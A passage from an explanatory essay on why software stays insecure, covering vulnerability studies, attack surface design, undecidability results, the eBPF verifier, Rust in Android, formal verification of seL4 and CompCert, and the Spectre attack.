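The pattern also differed between applications. In the mail program Roundcube, vulnerability density rose with average cyclomatic complexity, with a correlation of 0.88. In phpMyAdmin, a database management tool, density fell as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.93. A stronger predictor was whether a project published security resources, such as a contact address and a list of known vulnerabilities. The number of these resources correlated at 0.67 with the change in vulnerability density over two years. Publishing such resources does not repair code, but projects that do so probably also take security more seriously.

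In *Java vs. PHP*, Walden and colleagues compared PHP applications with 11 written in Java. Two measures of complexity predicted the change in vulnerability density in the Java applications, but none did in the PHP ones. Vulnerability density also varied much more between applications than between the two languages.

Code size therefore explains most of the link between complexity and vulnerabilities in these studies. None of them directly compared simple and complex code of equal length, so the exact share is unknown. The studies also provide little evidence about interactions between features, the kind of complexity that led to Log4Shell. Shin and colleagues measured how closely files were connected, but counting connections does not show which are dangerous. Walden and colleagues relied on an analyser, and the Apache Software Foundation thought automated scans were unlikely to find a flaw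 like Log4Shell.

### The attack surface is a design choice

Critics of the third claim reply that developers can add features without adding much attack surface. The table compares designs for the message server.

| Design | Functions | Channels | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact form | 42 | 1 | 3 |
| Form for anyone, running as root, with its own channel | 62 | 2 | 4 |
| Form for anyone, with an ordinary user's rights, on the existing channel | 54 | 1 | 3.3 |
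| Form for logged-in users only, otherwise the same | 46 | 1 | 3.3 |

The owner could also rewrite the six login functions to run with an ordinary user's rights, which would reduce their score from 30 to 18. The server could then offer a form to anyone and score 42 for functions, the same as it did without the form.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principles behind such designs in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One principle, economy of mechanism, is to keep the parts of a system that protect it as simple and small as possible. Ordinary use does not reveal mistakes in those parts, so someone has to read the code line by line, which is practical only if there is little of it. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised giving each program only the privileges it needs, as in the cheaper versions of the contact form, and denying access unless someone has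 explicitly granted it. Log4j broke the rule about denying access by looking up any address in a message unless an administrator had turned the feature off. Sandboxes and small operating-system kernels apply the same principles to whole systems.

SquirrelMail, one of the 14 PHP applications, shows that a design change can have a large effect. Its developers replaced the whole input-handling process in a single revision, adding code that cleaned up whatever users sent. The number of vulnerabilities flagged by the analyser fell sharply and, after one further repair, stayed constant even as the application grew. Across all 14 applications, code grew by 61 per cent between 2006 and 2008 while flagged vulnerabilities fell by 40 per cent. A few applications accounted for most of that improvement, and vulnerability density rose in eight of the 14.

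Some attack surface is unavoidable. A mail server, for example, has to accept messages from strangers to be useful. Designers can choose what else to expose and limit the damage an attacker could do through the exposed parts.

### Why features stay

Removing a feature nobody needs is the most direct way to reduce the attack surface, since it removes both the entry points and any defects behind them. Makers seldom do it, partly because they do not know who uses the feature. Log4j's maintainers have no list of customers, and developers had built the software into thousands of other packages. The few users who depend on an old option will notice its removal at once, while the attacks this prevents go unnoticed. The maker also saves little by deleting code that already works. The part of JNDI that made Log4Shell possible was still available, although it was less commonly used than it had once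 been.

Software makers often compromise by turning a risky feature off for new users and leaving it available to everyone else. Early versions of PHP had an option called `register_globals`, which automatically created program variables from whatever a visitor's browser sent. This let visitors set values that the programmer had never meant to expose. PHP's developers first turned the option off by default and only removed it in a later version. Users also have reasons to delay. Installing the repaired versions of Log4j risked disrupting working systems, and organisations had to weigh that risk against the danger of an attack.

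These obstacles are mostly economic, like the platform owner's fear of losing developers in Anderson's argument. A defender with full control of the design could remove the features, but would still need to find out which combinations were dangerous.

### Code written by AI

AI models that write code could make defects harder to find. In a footnote to its 2026 announcement, Mozilla warned that code may begin to exceed what people can understand as AI does more of the development. Defects could then become more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve, or faster. Mozilla considers it essential that people can still understand critical software such as browsers and operating systems.

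Mozilla offered no measurements to support the warning. Counting branches in AI-written code would not show whether it is right, because such counts predicted vulnerabilities poorly in human-written code. Code churn would be a better indicator, though the link Shin and colleagues found between churn and vulnerabilities might not hold for AI-written code. A more direct test would be to plant defects in human-written and AI-written programs of the same size and compare how many defects reviewers find in each.

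AI may also make dangerous combinations easier to find. After Log4Shell, the Apache Software Foundation guessed that an AI able to find that kind of architectural problem was probably a decade or more away. In April 2026, less than five years after Log4Shell became public, Mozilla reported that it had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans could find and Claude Mythos Preview could not. Mozilla's evidence came from Firefox, which its developers designed so that other people could understand it. Code that no human can follow would need a different test, because there would be no human experts to compare the model with.

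## What does undecidability rule out, and what does it leave possible?

The technical view's remaining claim is that correctness is undecidable in general. This claim rests on a proof, and its relevance to security depends on exactly what that proof establishes.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and predicting which a given program will do can be very hard. The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program could check these numbers in order and stop at the first one that is not such a sum. It would stop only if the conjecture is false, so predicting whether it stops would settle a problem that has been open since 1742. Running a program answers the question only if it stops, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day.

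The halting problem is to find an algorithm that takes any program and any input and reports correctly whether the program would eventually stop. The proof that no such algorithm exists goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. It starts by supposing that somebody has written one, called H. Since the text of a program is data like any other, a programmer could then write this:

```
contrary(text):
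    if H(text, text) reports "halts":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

The program `contrary` reads a program's text, uses H to check whether that program would halt when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When `contrary` is given its own text, H must report either that it halts or that it runs forever. If H reports that it halts, `contrary` loops forever. If H reports that it runs forever, `contrary` halts. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

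The argument does not depend on how H works, so a cleverer H would fail in the same way. A quantum computer would not help either. Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers, though perhaps exponentially more slowly, so a quantum computer cannot compute anything that an ordinary one could not, given enough time and memory.

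### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from halting to almost every question about what programs compute. A program computes a function that gives an output for each input on which the program stops and no output for the rest. Rice proved that if a set contains some, but not all, of the functions that programs compute, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's function is in the set.

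Rice's theorem covers only non-trivial properties of the function a program computes, meaning properties that some programs have and others lack. Two programs that sort a list compute the same function even if one is a hundred times slower, so the theorem does not cover their difference in speed. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that an algorithm can check whether a program's description has at most 100 states by counting them, because this is a property of the program's text. Fox likewise found that the theorem does not cover every trait people might want to check in a machine.

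Suppose that a company wants a checker that takes any program and reports whether it might ever send out the password file. Treat whatever a program sends as its output. Given any program P and any input x, a programmer can write a new program, Q:

```
Q:
    simulate P on x, discarding anything P tries to send
    send the password file
```

If P halts on x, the simulation ends and Q sends the file. If P runs forever, so does the simulation, and Q never sends the file. So Q leaks the file exactly when P halts on x. A checker that judged Q correctly for every P and x would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

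The general proof replaces the last line of Q. A program that runs forever without output either has the property or lacks it. Because the property is non-trivial, there is another program for which the opposite is true, and the new last line of Q runs that program after the simulation. A checker for the property would then show whether P halts.

The same argument works for some properties that depend on how a program runs, not only on the function it computes. For example, two programs with identical output can differ in whether they ever write outside a buffer. If the last line of Q is a buffer overflow, a checker for overflows would again solve the halting problem.

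Undecidability still allows an algorithm to detect every program that sends the password file. The algorithm runs the program on more and more inputs for more and more steps, and reports the program if it sends the file. If the program never sends the file, the search never ends, so this method cannot confirm that it never will.

### Passing on a right

Undecidability also appears in systems much simpler than programs. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies the rules by which computer users share files. It represents permissions as a table, the access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object (a file or another subject). Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object, such as read or execute. Users change the table through fixed commands, which test whether particular rights are present and then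 add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. The commands contain no loops or arithmetic.

In their example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and gives Joe the right to execute one and read the other. Before doing so, Sam might reasonably ask whether Joe could pass these rights to a stranger. Harrison and colleagues call a table safe for a right if no sequence of commands can add that right to a cell that lacked it. (To make the question useful, Sam first removes himself and anyone else he trusts from the table.)

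Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm decides safety for every system of this kind, by showing that the table can imitate a Turing machine, the idealised computer in Turing's proof. The machine reads and writes symbols in a row of cells, one cell at a time. Each cell becomes a subject that owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself, and so does the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes a few rights and adds others. When the machine needs a new cell, a command creates a new subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine halts, so anyone who could decide safety could solve the halting problem. They add that safety can be undecidable even for a single fixed set of commands, if those commands imitate a machine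 that can run any program.

An algorithm can decide safety if each command performs only one operation, because a table that can leak a right can do so within a limited number of steps. For a system with g rights, s subjects and o objects, the leak needs at most g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1 commands to prepare it. With four rights and only Sam and Joe in the table, that is 4 × 3 × 3 + 1 = 37 commands. Harrison and colleagues admitted that these systems were too limited to be realistic. The later take-grant model is more useful. Its four fixed rules pass on rights, remove them and create new objects, and an algorithm can decide safety in time proportional to the size of the system.

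### Detecting viruses

In *Computer Viruses*, Fred Cohen (1987) applied the argument of `contrary` to viruses, which he defined as programs that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of themselves, possibly a changed one. Suppose a detector D can correctly judge whether any program is a virus. Cohen sketched a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D reports that it is harmless, so D is wrong whichever verdict it gives.

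Cohen also showed that the danger was practical. In November 1983 he hid a virus in a new program on a shared Unix system and announced the program on its bulletin board. In each of five attacks, the virus gained complete control of the system in under an hour, and once in under five minutes. The administrators then banned further experiments.

Every virus can be caught by some detector, but no single detector catches every virus without also flagging harmless programs, so the defender has to keep updating the detector or accept some mistakes. Cohen's example virus put the line 1234567 at the start of each infected file to avoid infecting it twice. A scanner could stop this virus by refusing to run files that began with that line, but the attacker could then change the marker to 123456. Cohen suggested that users might tolerate false alarms and missed viruses if the detector caught most viruses.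 Evans (2017) drew the same practical conclusion, that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*.

Cohen's definition of a virus includes some useful programs, such as a compiler that compiles a new version of itself. Even a perfect detector of viruses under this definition would therefore not separate harmful programs from useful ones.

### Simple inputs

The argument most relevant to everyday insecurity is about program inputs. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) proposed treating a program's valid inputs as a language with a grammar. The program's parser reads each input, works out its structure and rejects it if it is invalid. An attacker's input is then a sentence that the parser should have rejected, or one that different parsers interpret differently.

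One of their examples is the certificate with which a website proves its identity to a browser. The format is so complicated that programmers wrote their parsers by hand, and the parsers disagreed. The researchers considered a certificate that named the attacker's own site, two banks, and an asterisk. The OpenSSL library returned only the first name, the attacker's site, so a check that relied on it would miss the others. Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks, and Firefox accepted it for any site.

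Sassaman and colleagues concluded from such cases that designers should make input formats as simple as the task allows, and that programs that exchange messages should interpret them identically. Simple formats make identical interpretation easier to achieve. If a machine with a fixed number of states can read a format, an algorithm can compare two grammars for it and decide whether they describe the same inputs. For some more complex formats, no algorithm can. The comparison works only on grammars, so developers have to generate their parsers from a grammar to benefit from it. Two handwritten parsers in C are ordinary programs, so Rice's theorem applies to them however simple the format is.

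Log4j broke the first rule by looking for commands in messages that needed to be nothing more than plain text.

Sassaman and colleagues went further and claimed that a system whose inputs cannot be simply parsed "cannot in practice be made secure". Their example, the database query language SQL, does not support this. Many websites insert what a visitor types into an SQL query, so a visitor can sometimes type text that the database treats as part of the command. They considered validating SQL hopeless because a feature added to the language lets it express any computation. But a parser can decide whether a text is a well-formed SQL query, just as a Java compiler can decide whether a text is a well-formed Java program. No algorithm can decide what every such query will do. Their remedy, to define the small part of SQL that the application needs and accept nothing else, is still good.

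In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues attributed input-handling bugs to "avoidable weaknesses in the development process". That is more accurate than calling the bugs impossible to prevent, since designers choose the input formats.

### What the theorem allows

Rice's theorem concerns a single algorithm that judges every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Dropping any one of these requirements makes useful checks possible.

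The most obvious possibility is to prove something about one program. With a length check, the function `store` becomes:

```
void store(char *message) {
    char buffer[24];
    if (strlen(message) > 23) return;
    strcpy(buffer, message);
}
```

`strlen` counts the characters before the closing zero, so a message that passes the check has at most 23. `strcpy` then writes at most 24 characters, including the zero, into a buffer with room for 24. This proves that `store` never overflows the buffer, provided that every message ends in a zero and the compiler and processor work correctly. The proof of seL4, an entire operating-system kernel, uses the same kind of reasoning, with a machine checking each step.

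Undecidability does not strictly apply to a single yes-or-no question about a single program, because either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct algorithm for answering it. Finding out which one is correct may still be hard, as the Goldbach program shows.

Another possibility is sound analysis, a check that never passes a program with the fault it looks for, but may reject good programs. Type checkers, which confirm that a program does not mix up kinds of data, are the most common example. A Java compiler rejects this fragment:

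```
int size = 24;
if (size < 0) {
    size = "none";
}
```

The third line would put text into a variable meant for whole numbers. It can never run, since 24 is not less than 0, but the compiler checks every line without working out which ones will run. Programmers accept this because they rarely need such code and can easily rewrite it. Harrison and colleagues pointed to a similar test for programming-language grammars. No algorithm can recognise every unambiguous grammar, but a grammar that passes the LR(k) test is always unambiguous, and most programming languages have grammars that pass.

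Every sound checker for a property like the one about the password file must reject some good programs, and it is possible to construct one of them from the checker itself:

```
R:
    if the checker passes R:
        send the password file
    otherwise:
        stop
```

A sound checker cannot pass R, because R would then send the file. Since the checker doesn't pass it, R stops without sending anything, so the checker has failed to pass a harmless program. The checker's maker could add an exception for R, but the new checker would reject another harmless program of the same kind, so sound checkers can keep improving but can never become complete.

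A programming language can also be restricted so that some properties of its programs can always be checked. If every loop's number of repetitions must be fixed before it starts, every program halts, so the halting problem is decidable for that language. Other questions may remain undecidable. A program in this language can check whether an even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but deciding whether it will ever answer "no" would settle Goldbach's question. Regular expressions, which describe simple patterns of text such as dates or postcodes, are weaker still, and an algorithm can decide whether any two of them match the same texts.

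Finite systems are decidable as well. A real computer has limited memory, so it has a finite number of states, and a program that returns to an earlier state without new input will repeat itself forever. A checker could therefore, in principle, examine every state. An electronic lock that shuts after three wrong codes has only a handful of states, which a person can check on paper. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible contents, a number with 2,467 digits, which is too many to check one by one.

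Harrison and colleagues found the same for their access matrices. If no command can create new subjects or objects, safety is decidable, but it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A table with 10 subjects, 20 objects and 4 rights has 800 entries that are each present or absent, so there are 2^800 possible tables. Cohen confused intractability with undecidability when he described proving programs correct as NP-complete. NP-complete problems are decidable but probably slow to solve, whereas proving programs correct is undecidable in general. Intractability also describes the worst case, and a particular large system may have a structure that makes it easy to check.

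Finally, a checker can rely on the program's author to send a proof of safety along with the code. Finding such a proof can be arbitrarily hard, but checking a finished one is a mechanical task that always ends.

### The eBPF verifier

Linux uses several of these methods at once. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, to monitor the machine or filter network traffic, for example. A faulty program there could read or damage anything in memory. So when a user loads one, a part of the kernel called the verifier checks that it terminates on every input and is memory safe, meaning that it reads and writes only the memory it is entitled to. This doesn't contradict Turing's result, because the verifier rejects any program that it cannot prove will terminate.

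*Keel* (2026), a paper about proof checking for eBPF, explains why the verifier also rejects some safe programs. The verifier tracks the possible values of variables but mostly does not record how they depend on each other. Suppose a program has a number x between 0 and 24, calculates y = 24 − x, and reads position x + y of a buffer with 32 places. The position is always 24. An analyser that records only that x and y each lie between 0 and 24 calculates that the position might be as high as 48, and rejects the program.

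The eBPF verifier cannot reject every doubtful program without also rejecting a large set of valid ones, according to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024). It also has to finish within a limited time, so it skips paths through a program that look equivalent to paths it has already examined. If it wrongly treats two paths as equivalent, an unsafe program can get through. The verifier has also become large, and it changes with every kernel release as users ask for more.

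The verifier itself has defects. *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* (2023) counted 56 publicly listed eBPF vulnerabilities between 2010 and 2023, most of them in the verifier, and described the verifier as too big and complex to verify formally as a whole. *SafeBPF* (2024) found that 28 of 41 verifier vulnerabilities, about 68 per cent, concerned memory safety. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) drew on a wider set of sources, adding kernel repairs and automated bug reports to the public lists. It found most of the failures in the runtime, where accepted programs interact with the rest of the kernel, and fewer in the verifier. The difference probably comes from the sources, since kernel developers fix many faults that never receive a public vulnerability number.

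A perfect verifier would still enforce only its specification. *Heimdall* (2026), on a tool that translates eBPF programs into Rust, describes nine real bugs in programs that the verifier had accepted, eight of which developers have acknowledged and fixed. One program, filetop, copied 4,096 bytes for every file name, regardless of its length, because it read as many bytes as the destination could hold. This mistake is the reverse of the overflow in `store`. Each copy exposed about 4 KB of neighbouring kernel memory to ordinary programs, including addresses that reveal the kernel's location in memory, which Linux randomises to hinder attackers. Another of the nine bugs is a leak of a kind that the verifier is not meant to prevent.

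A research system called BCF lets the verifier accept more safe programs. When the verifier can't tell whether a step is safe, it pauses while a solver outside the kernel looks for a proof, which a small checker inside the kernel then examines. In principle, the new proofs can be trusted as long as that checker is correct. But *Keel* reports 13 previously unknown bugs in BCF's checker, found while writing a precise specification for such checkers. Some could let unsafe programs through, and the paper shows how an attacker could forge a proof. *Keel* replaces the checker with one that has its own machine-checked proof of correctness. Checking a proof is decidable and fairly simple, so undecidability did not cause these bugs.

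### Does insecurity follow?

The undecidability of correctness does not imply that software is insecure, because engineers choose which programs to write and can avoid a design whose safety they cannot establish. The proofs rely on programs, such as `contrary` and R, that are constructed only to defeat a checker. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification". They added that these researchers would have to work on restricted or individual cases and had undoubtedly realised this already.

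Undecidability also does not explain the flaws in `store` and Log4j. Such flaws could exist even in a program that is easy to check, if nobody had checked it.

The inference is stronger where the defender does not choose the program. Mail services scan attachments that strangers wrote, and browsers run code from any website a user visits. An attacker who knows how the checker works can write a program to get past it, as Cohen's example of the changed marker shows. Even here the defender can refuse programs that fail a sound check, or restrict what a program can do while it runs. Nobody can predict for every program whether it will try to send the password file, but an operating system can deny programs access to the file. The operating system is also software, though, and may have defects.

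Undecidability rules out a universal checker, so every method has drawbacks. Sound analysis rejects some good programs. Restricted languages and formats cannot express some useful things, and proofs of individual programs take labour, often a great deal of it. Testing and virus scanning avoid some of these drawbacks but miss faults. Better tools can reduce the drawbacks for the programs that people want to write. Undecidability sets no lower limit on them for any particular program, but it does mean that no tool can eliminate them for every program.

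Often the easiest choice is to do without a feature. Most Linux distributions now turn eBPF off by default for users without special privileges because verifier bugs keep appearing, according to *SafeBPF*. Ordinary users lose the feature, including any safe programs they might have written with it.

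## Can software be built without the defects?

Rust, a language for operating systems and other software close to the hardware, extends the kind of checking a Java compiler does to how a program uses memory, which prevents a class of defects. Formal verification can rule out every departure from a specification, but it takes far more work.

### A language that refuses the mistake

A program can break memory safety by overflowing a buffer, as `store` does, or by freeing memory and then continuing to use the old address, which may by then hold something else.

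In Rust, every value has one owner, a variable that is responsible for it. When the owner goes out of use, the program releases the memory. Other parts of the program can borrow the value through a reference. At any moment there may be many references that can only read the value or a single one that can change it, but not both. The compiler checks these rules before the program ever runs. It rejects this fragment:

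```
let mut names = vec!["Ann", "Bob"];
let first = &names[0];
names.push("Cleo");
println!("{}", first);
```

The second line borrows the first name in a list, and the third adds a name to the list. If the list has no room left, the program moves it to a larger block of memory and frees the old one, leaving `first` pointing to freed memory. An equivalent C++ program would compile, and might print the right name for years. Rust's compiler rejects the program because the third line changes the list while `first` is still in use. It would do so even if the list had room for Cleo and the program were safe. Rice's theorem allows this kind of sound analysis, and the programmer can satisfy it by printing the first name before adding the new one.

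Ownership rules cannot catch an overlong message, because nobody knows its length until it arrives. Rust therefore also checks positions in a buffer while the program runs. If the program tries to write to a 25th place in a buffer of 24, it stops at once, so the sender can still halt it but cannot take it over.

Some necessary code does not fit these rules. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (Paaßen and Davi, 2026) gives the example of a mutex, a lock that lets several parts of a program take turns changing the same data. For such cases Rust has `unsafe` blocks, in which the programmer can access memory through a raw address that the compiler has not checked.

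### Android's Rust code

Google has been adding Rust to Android alongside C and C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, November 2025) reports that Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, and that its developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in that code, which they fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million lines for Android's C and C++ code.

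A rate estimated from one vulnerability is very uncertain. If such vulnerabilities occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and observing one gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.025 to 5.6 for the true average. Dividing by 5 MLOC gives 0.005 to 1.1 vulnerabilities per MLOC. Even the top of that range is about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

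It is harder to tell whether Google counted the same thing in both languages. Its figure of 1,000 per MLOC for C and C++ is about 90 times the highest density in the table of older operating systems, 11.2 for Windows NT 4.0, so it probably includes many flaws that Google's own testers found. People have also had longer to search the C and C++ code. The amount of Rust may also be off, since *RustGo* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2026) puts the Rust in Android's open-source project at about 1.5 MLOC, which would raise Rust's density to 0.67. These uncertainties don't come close to explaining a thousandfold difference, because searchers would have to have missed hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Rust code for every one they found.

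About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, is in `unsafe` blocks. If those lines were as dangerous as C, they would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep is not certain why the actual number is so much lower. His suggested explanations are that reviewers examine these blocks more closely, that programmers wrap them in small units whose safety one person can check, and that most of Rust's checks still work inside them. The one near-miss was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads images. Android's memory allocator surrounds large buffers with pages that no program may touch, so the overflow would have caused only a crash.

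Programmers elsewhere have been less successful. RustSec, a public database of vulnerabilities in Rust packages, has over 900 entries, and Paaßen and Davi attribute at least 230 of them to memory-safety bugs in unsafe code. Yu and colleagues attribute 131 of the 581 entries from 2016 to 2023 to such bugs. The bugs all originate in unsafe code, but the invalid memory access can happen in safe code. Unsafe code may free an object that safe code still references, and the safe code then reads memory that belongs to something else. The compiler's guarantee for the safe 90-odd per cent of a program therefore holds only if the unsafe code is correct.

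Roughly three-quarters of RustSec's entries are vulnerabilities other than memory-safety flaws. In Android as a whole, memory-safety flaws fell below 20 per cent of all vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, against an industry norm of about 70 per cent, so Rust's memory rules cannot prevent most of the vulnerabilities that remain. Some of these are arithmetic errors. In the released version of a program, Rust does not by default check whether a sum fits in the space reserved for it, so 200 + 100 in an eight-bit number gives 44. Log4Shell involved no memory error and could have happened as easily in Rust.

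The Android figures also bear on whether insecurity persists because safety is expensive. Medium and large changes written in Rust were about a quarter as likely as C++ changes to be withdrawn after being accepted, and they spent about 25 per cent less time in code review. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, but it did not assign tasks to languages at random, and teams may have kept the most awkward ones in C++. If the advantage is real, preventing this class of defect in new code costs less than tolerating it. Makers such as Mozilla still have the C++ they wrote in earlier decades.

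### Proving a kernel correct

Rust's compiler checks one property, the same for every program, whereas formal verification can cover everything a particular program does. The best-known formally verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel for embedded devices. Any fault in a kernel could be disastrous, because a kernel has complete control of the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which contains only the mechanisms that need this control. Drivers and other services run as ordinary programs on top of it.

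According to *seL4*, the project's main paper, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, which is a readable form of the processor's own instructions. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, leaving out only the C that starts the kernel. The designers described the kernel at three levels. The top level, an abstract specification, defines what each operation does. For example, it allows the kernel to run any ready program next. An executable specification then fixes a method for choosing the program, in this case taking turns by priority. The C code implements that method with linked lists and pointers.

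The team proved that the C code can never do anything the abstract specification forbids, by showing that the executable specification allows every step the C code can take and that the abstract specification allows every step of the executable one. The proof places no restriction on the programs that run on the kernel, so it holds even for programs written to attack the kernel. It implies, among other things, that the kernel never overflows a buffer, that it responds to malicious input with an error message instead of crashing, and that every call to the kernel finishes. The halting problem did not prevent the team from proving that every call finishes, because they had to prove it only for their own code.

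People wrote the proof, which has 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of C, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked each step. While proving that the C code matched the executable specification, the team found 160 bugs, only 16 of which had been caught by testing, early use and static analysis. Many of the 160 could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The 160 bugs amount to about 20 per KLOC, close to what Microsoft's testers were finding before release. An earlier stage of the proof had led to some 500 changes to the two specifications, about half of them because of design mistakes.

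Designing, specifying and coding the seL4 kernel took about 30 person-months. The proof took about 20 person-years, 9 of them for general, reusable tools and libraries. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives a rounder total of 25 person-years. The team expected a second, similar kernel to take 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof. That total is twice the standard estimate for a kernel of the same size built without proof. At 6 person-years for 7,500 lines, proving a product of 10 million lines would take 8,000 person-years.

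That sum assumes that the cost grows in proportion to the code, and the team's experience of changing seL4 suggests that it grows faster.

| Change to seL4 | Change to the code | Work to restore the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A call that combines several existing calls | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 37% more code in the prototype, and changes to 12% of the old code | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
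| A faster way for programs to reply to each other | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last change was small but took about 17 per cent as much effort as the original proof. It broke invariants (statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does) that much of the rest of the kernel relied on. Every new function has to preserve every invariant, and the invariants took up 80 per cent of the effort in the earlier stage of the proof. Nobody could judge the danger of combining features from the connections between files in Firefox or Linux, but the seL4 proof required people to work through every such combination, and the time this took was recorded.

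The team could keep the cost down because it controlled the design. It limited the kernel to one processor at a time, kept interrupts off during nearly all kernel work, and avoided parts of C that are hard to reason about. The defender Anderson imagined can only test and patch somebody else's product, and so has none of these options.

seL4's maintainers report that no defect in functional correctness has come to light in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009, over more than 15 years of testing and use. They have an interest in the claim, but they also report the failures around it. Versions of the kernel that the proof does not cover, such as the one for several processors, have had defects, and so has every kind of unverified code in the verified versions.

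### What testers found in verified software

Outsiders have also tried to break verified programs. One is CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another.

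CompCert also had bugs at first. When a program compared −1 with a value that could only be 0 or 1, the compiled code treated −1 as the larger. This bug and five like it were in the part of the compiler that first reads the C text, which the proof did not cover. Two more came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the oversized numbers, so these two bugs could not do harm unnoticed.

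Random testing found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, which rearranges code to make it faster. Of the 79 bugs the testers reported in GCC, a widely used compiler, 49 were in the corresponding part. CompCert's developer extended the proof partly in response to the testers' reports, and by early 2011 they could no longer make the newest version produce wrong code after about six years of processor time. Random testing cannot show that no such bugs exist, but within hours it had made each of the commercial compilers tested produce wrong code.

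*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which have to agree even when messages go missing or machines crash. The protocols for reaching agreement are notoriously hard to program. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found 16.

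None of the 16 bugs was in a protocol, although the researchers searched specifically for protocol bugs and know many examples from unverified systems. Eleven involved the shim layer, the thin code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two of those could make a tool accept an incorrect program. The last two were in specifications.

The shim bugs were mostly ordinary mistakes, and nine of the eleven made servers crash or hang. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not check for these characters in client input, so a client could hide a second command inside the first, as in SQL injection. Verdi also deleted its old backup of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost both. In another Verdi bug, when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function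 generated from verified code called itself so many times that it ran out of memory and crashed. The function was correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

The faulty connecting code was only a few hundred lines per system, so testers know where to look. A toolkit the researchers built for this purpose detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

### The specification

*The Proof*, from the seL4 designers at Trustworthy Systems, describes the danger of a faulty specification: formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

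Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a server that receives an instruction to pay someone £50 must make sure it carries it out only once. IronFleet's verified server did this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the protection off by changing seven lines of the program, and the altered server still passed verification because the specification had never required the protection. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known this, and that their understanding of linearizability, the property they had proved, did not include the protection. That may be so, but a customer who was told the server was verified might well have expected it.

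The other specification bug, in Chapar, was a slip in a test that was supposed to confirm that a photograph had arrived before the message announcing it. The programmer checked the message again instead of the photograph, so the test could never fail.

Developers can also use changes like the seven-line one to find such gaps. They break a program on purpose, rerun the proof checker, and investigate if the proof still passes. seL4's maintainers also run ordinary tests on verified code to check whether the specification is what they intended. Neither method guarantees that a specification is complete.

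### The hardware

A proof about a program includes a description of the machine that runs it, and that description is incomplete. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the kernel's proof, including that the assembly and start-up code are correct and that the processor works as its makers describe. The proof also assumes that devices that can write to memory without going through the processor do not overwrite the kernel, so their drivers must be verified too. On some processors the project no longer has to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool proves that the machine code matches the C.

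Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits a gap in nearly all such descriptions. Consider a program that checks a position before reading from a buffer:

```
if (i < 24)
    x = table[buffer[i] * 64];
```

The check is correct, and the program never uses a byte from outside the buffer. But modern processors save time by predicting the result of a check and continuing before it is known. After the check has passed many times, the processor predicts that it will pass again. An attacker who then supplies i = 1,000 makes it briefly read a byte far beyond the buffer. If that byte is 83, the processor fetches position 83 × 64 = 5,312 of the table. When the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the part of the table it fetched stays in the cache, a small and very fast memory. An attacker who can time reads from different parts of the table will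 find that one is faster and learn that the byte was 83. By repeating this with other values of i, the attacker can read out a password one byte at a time.

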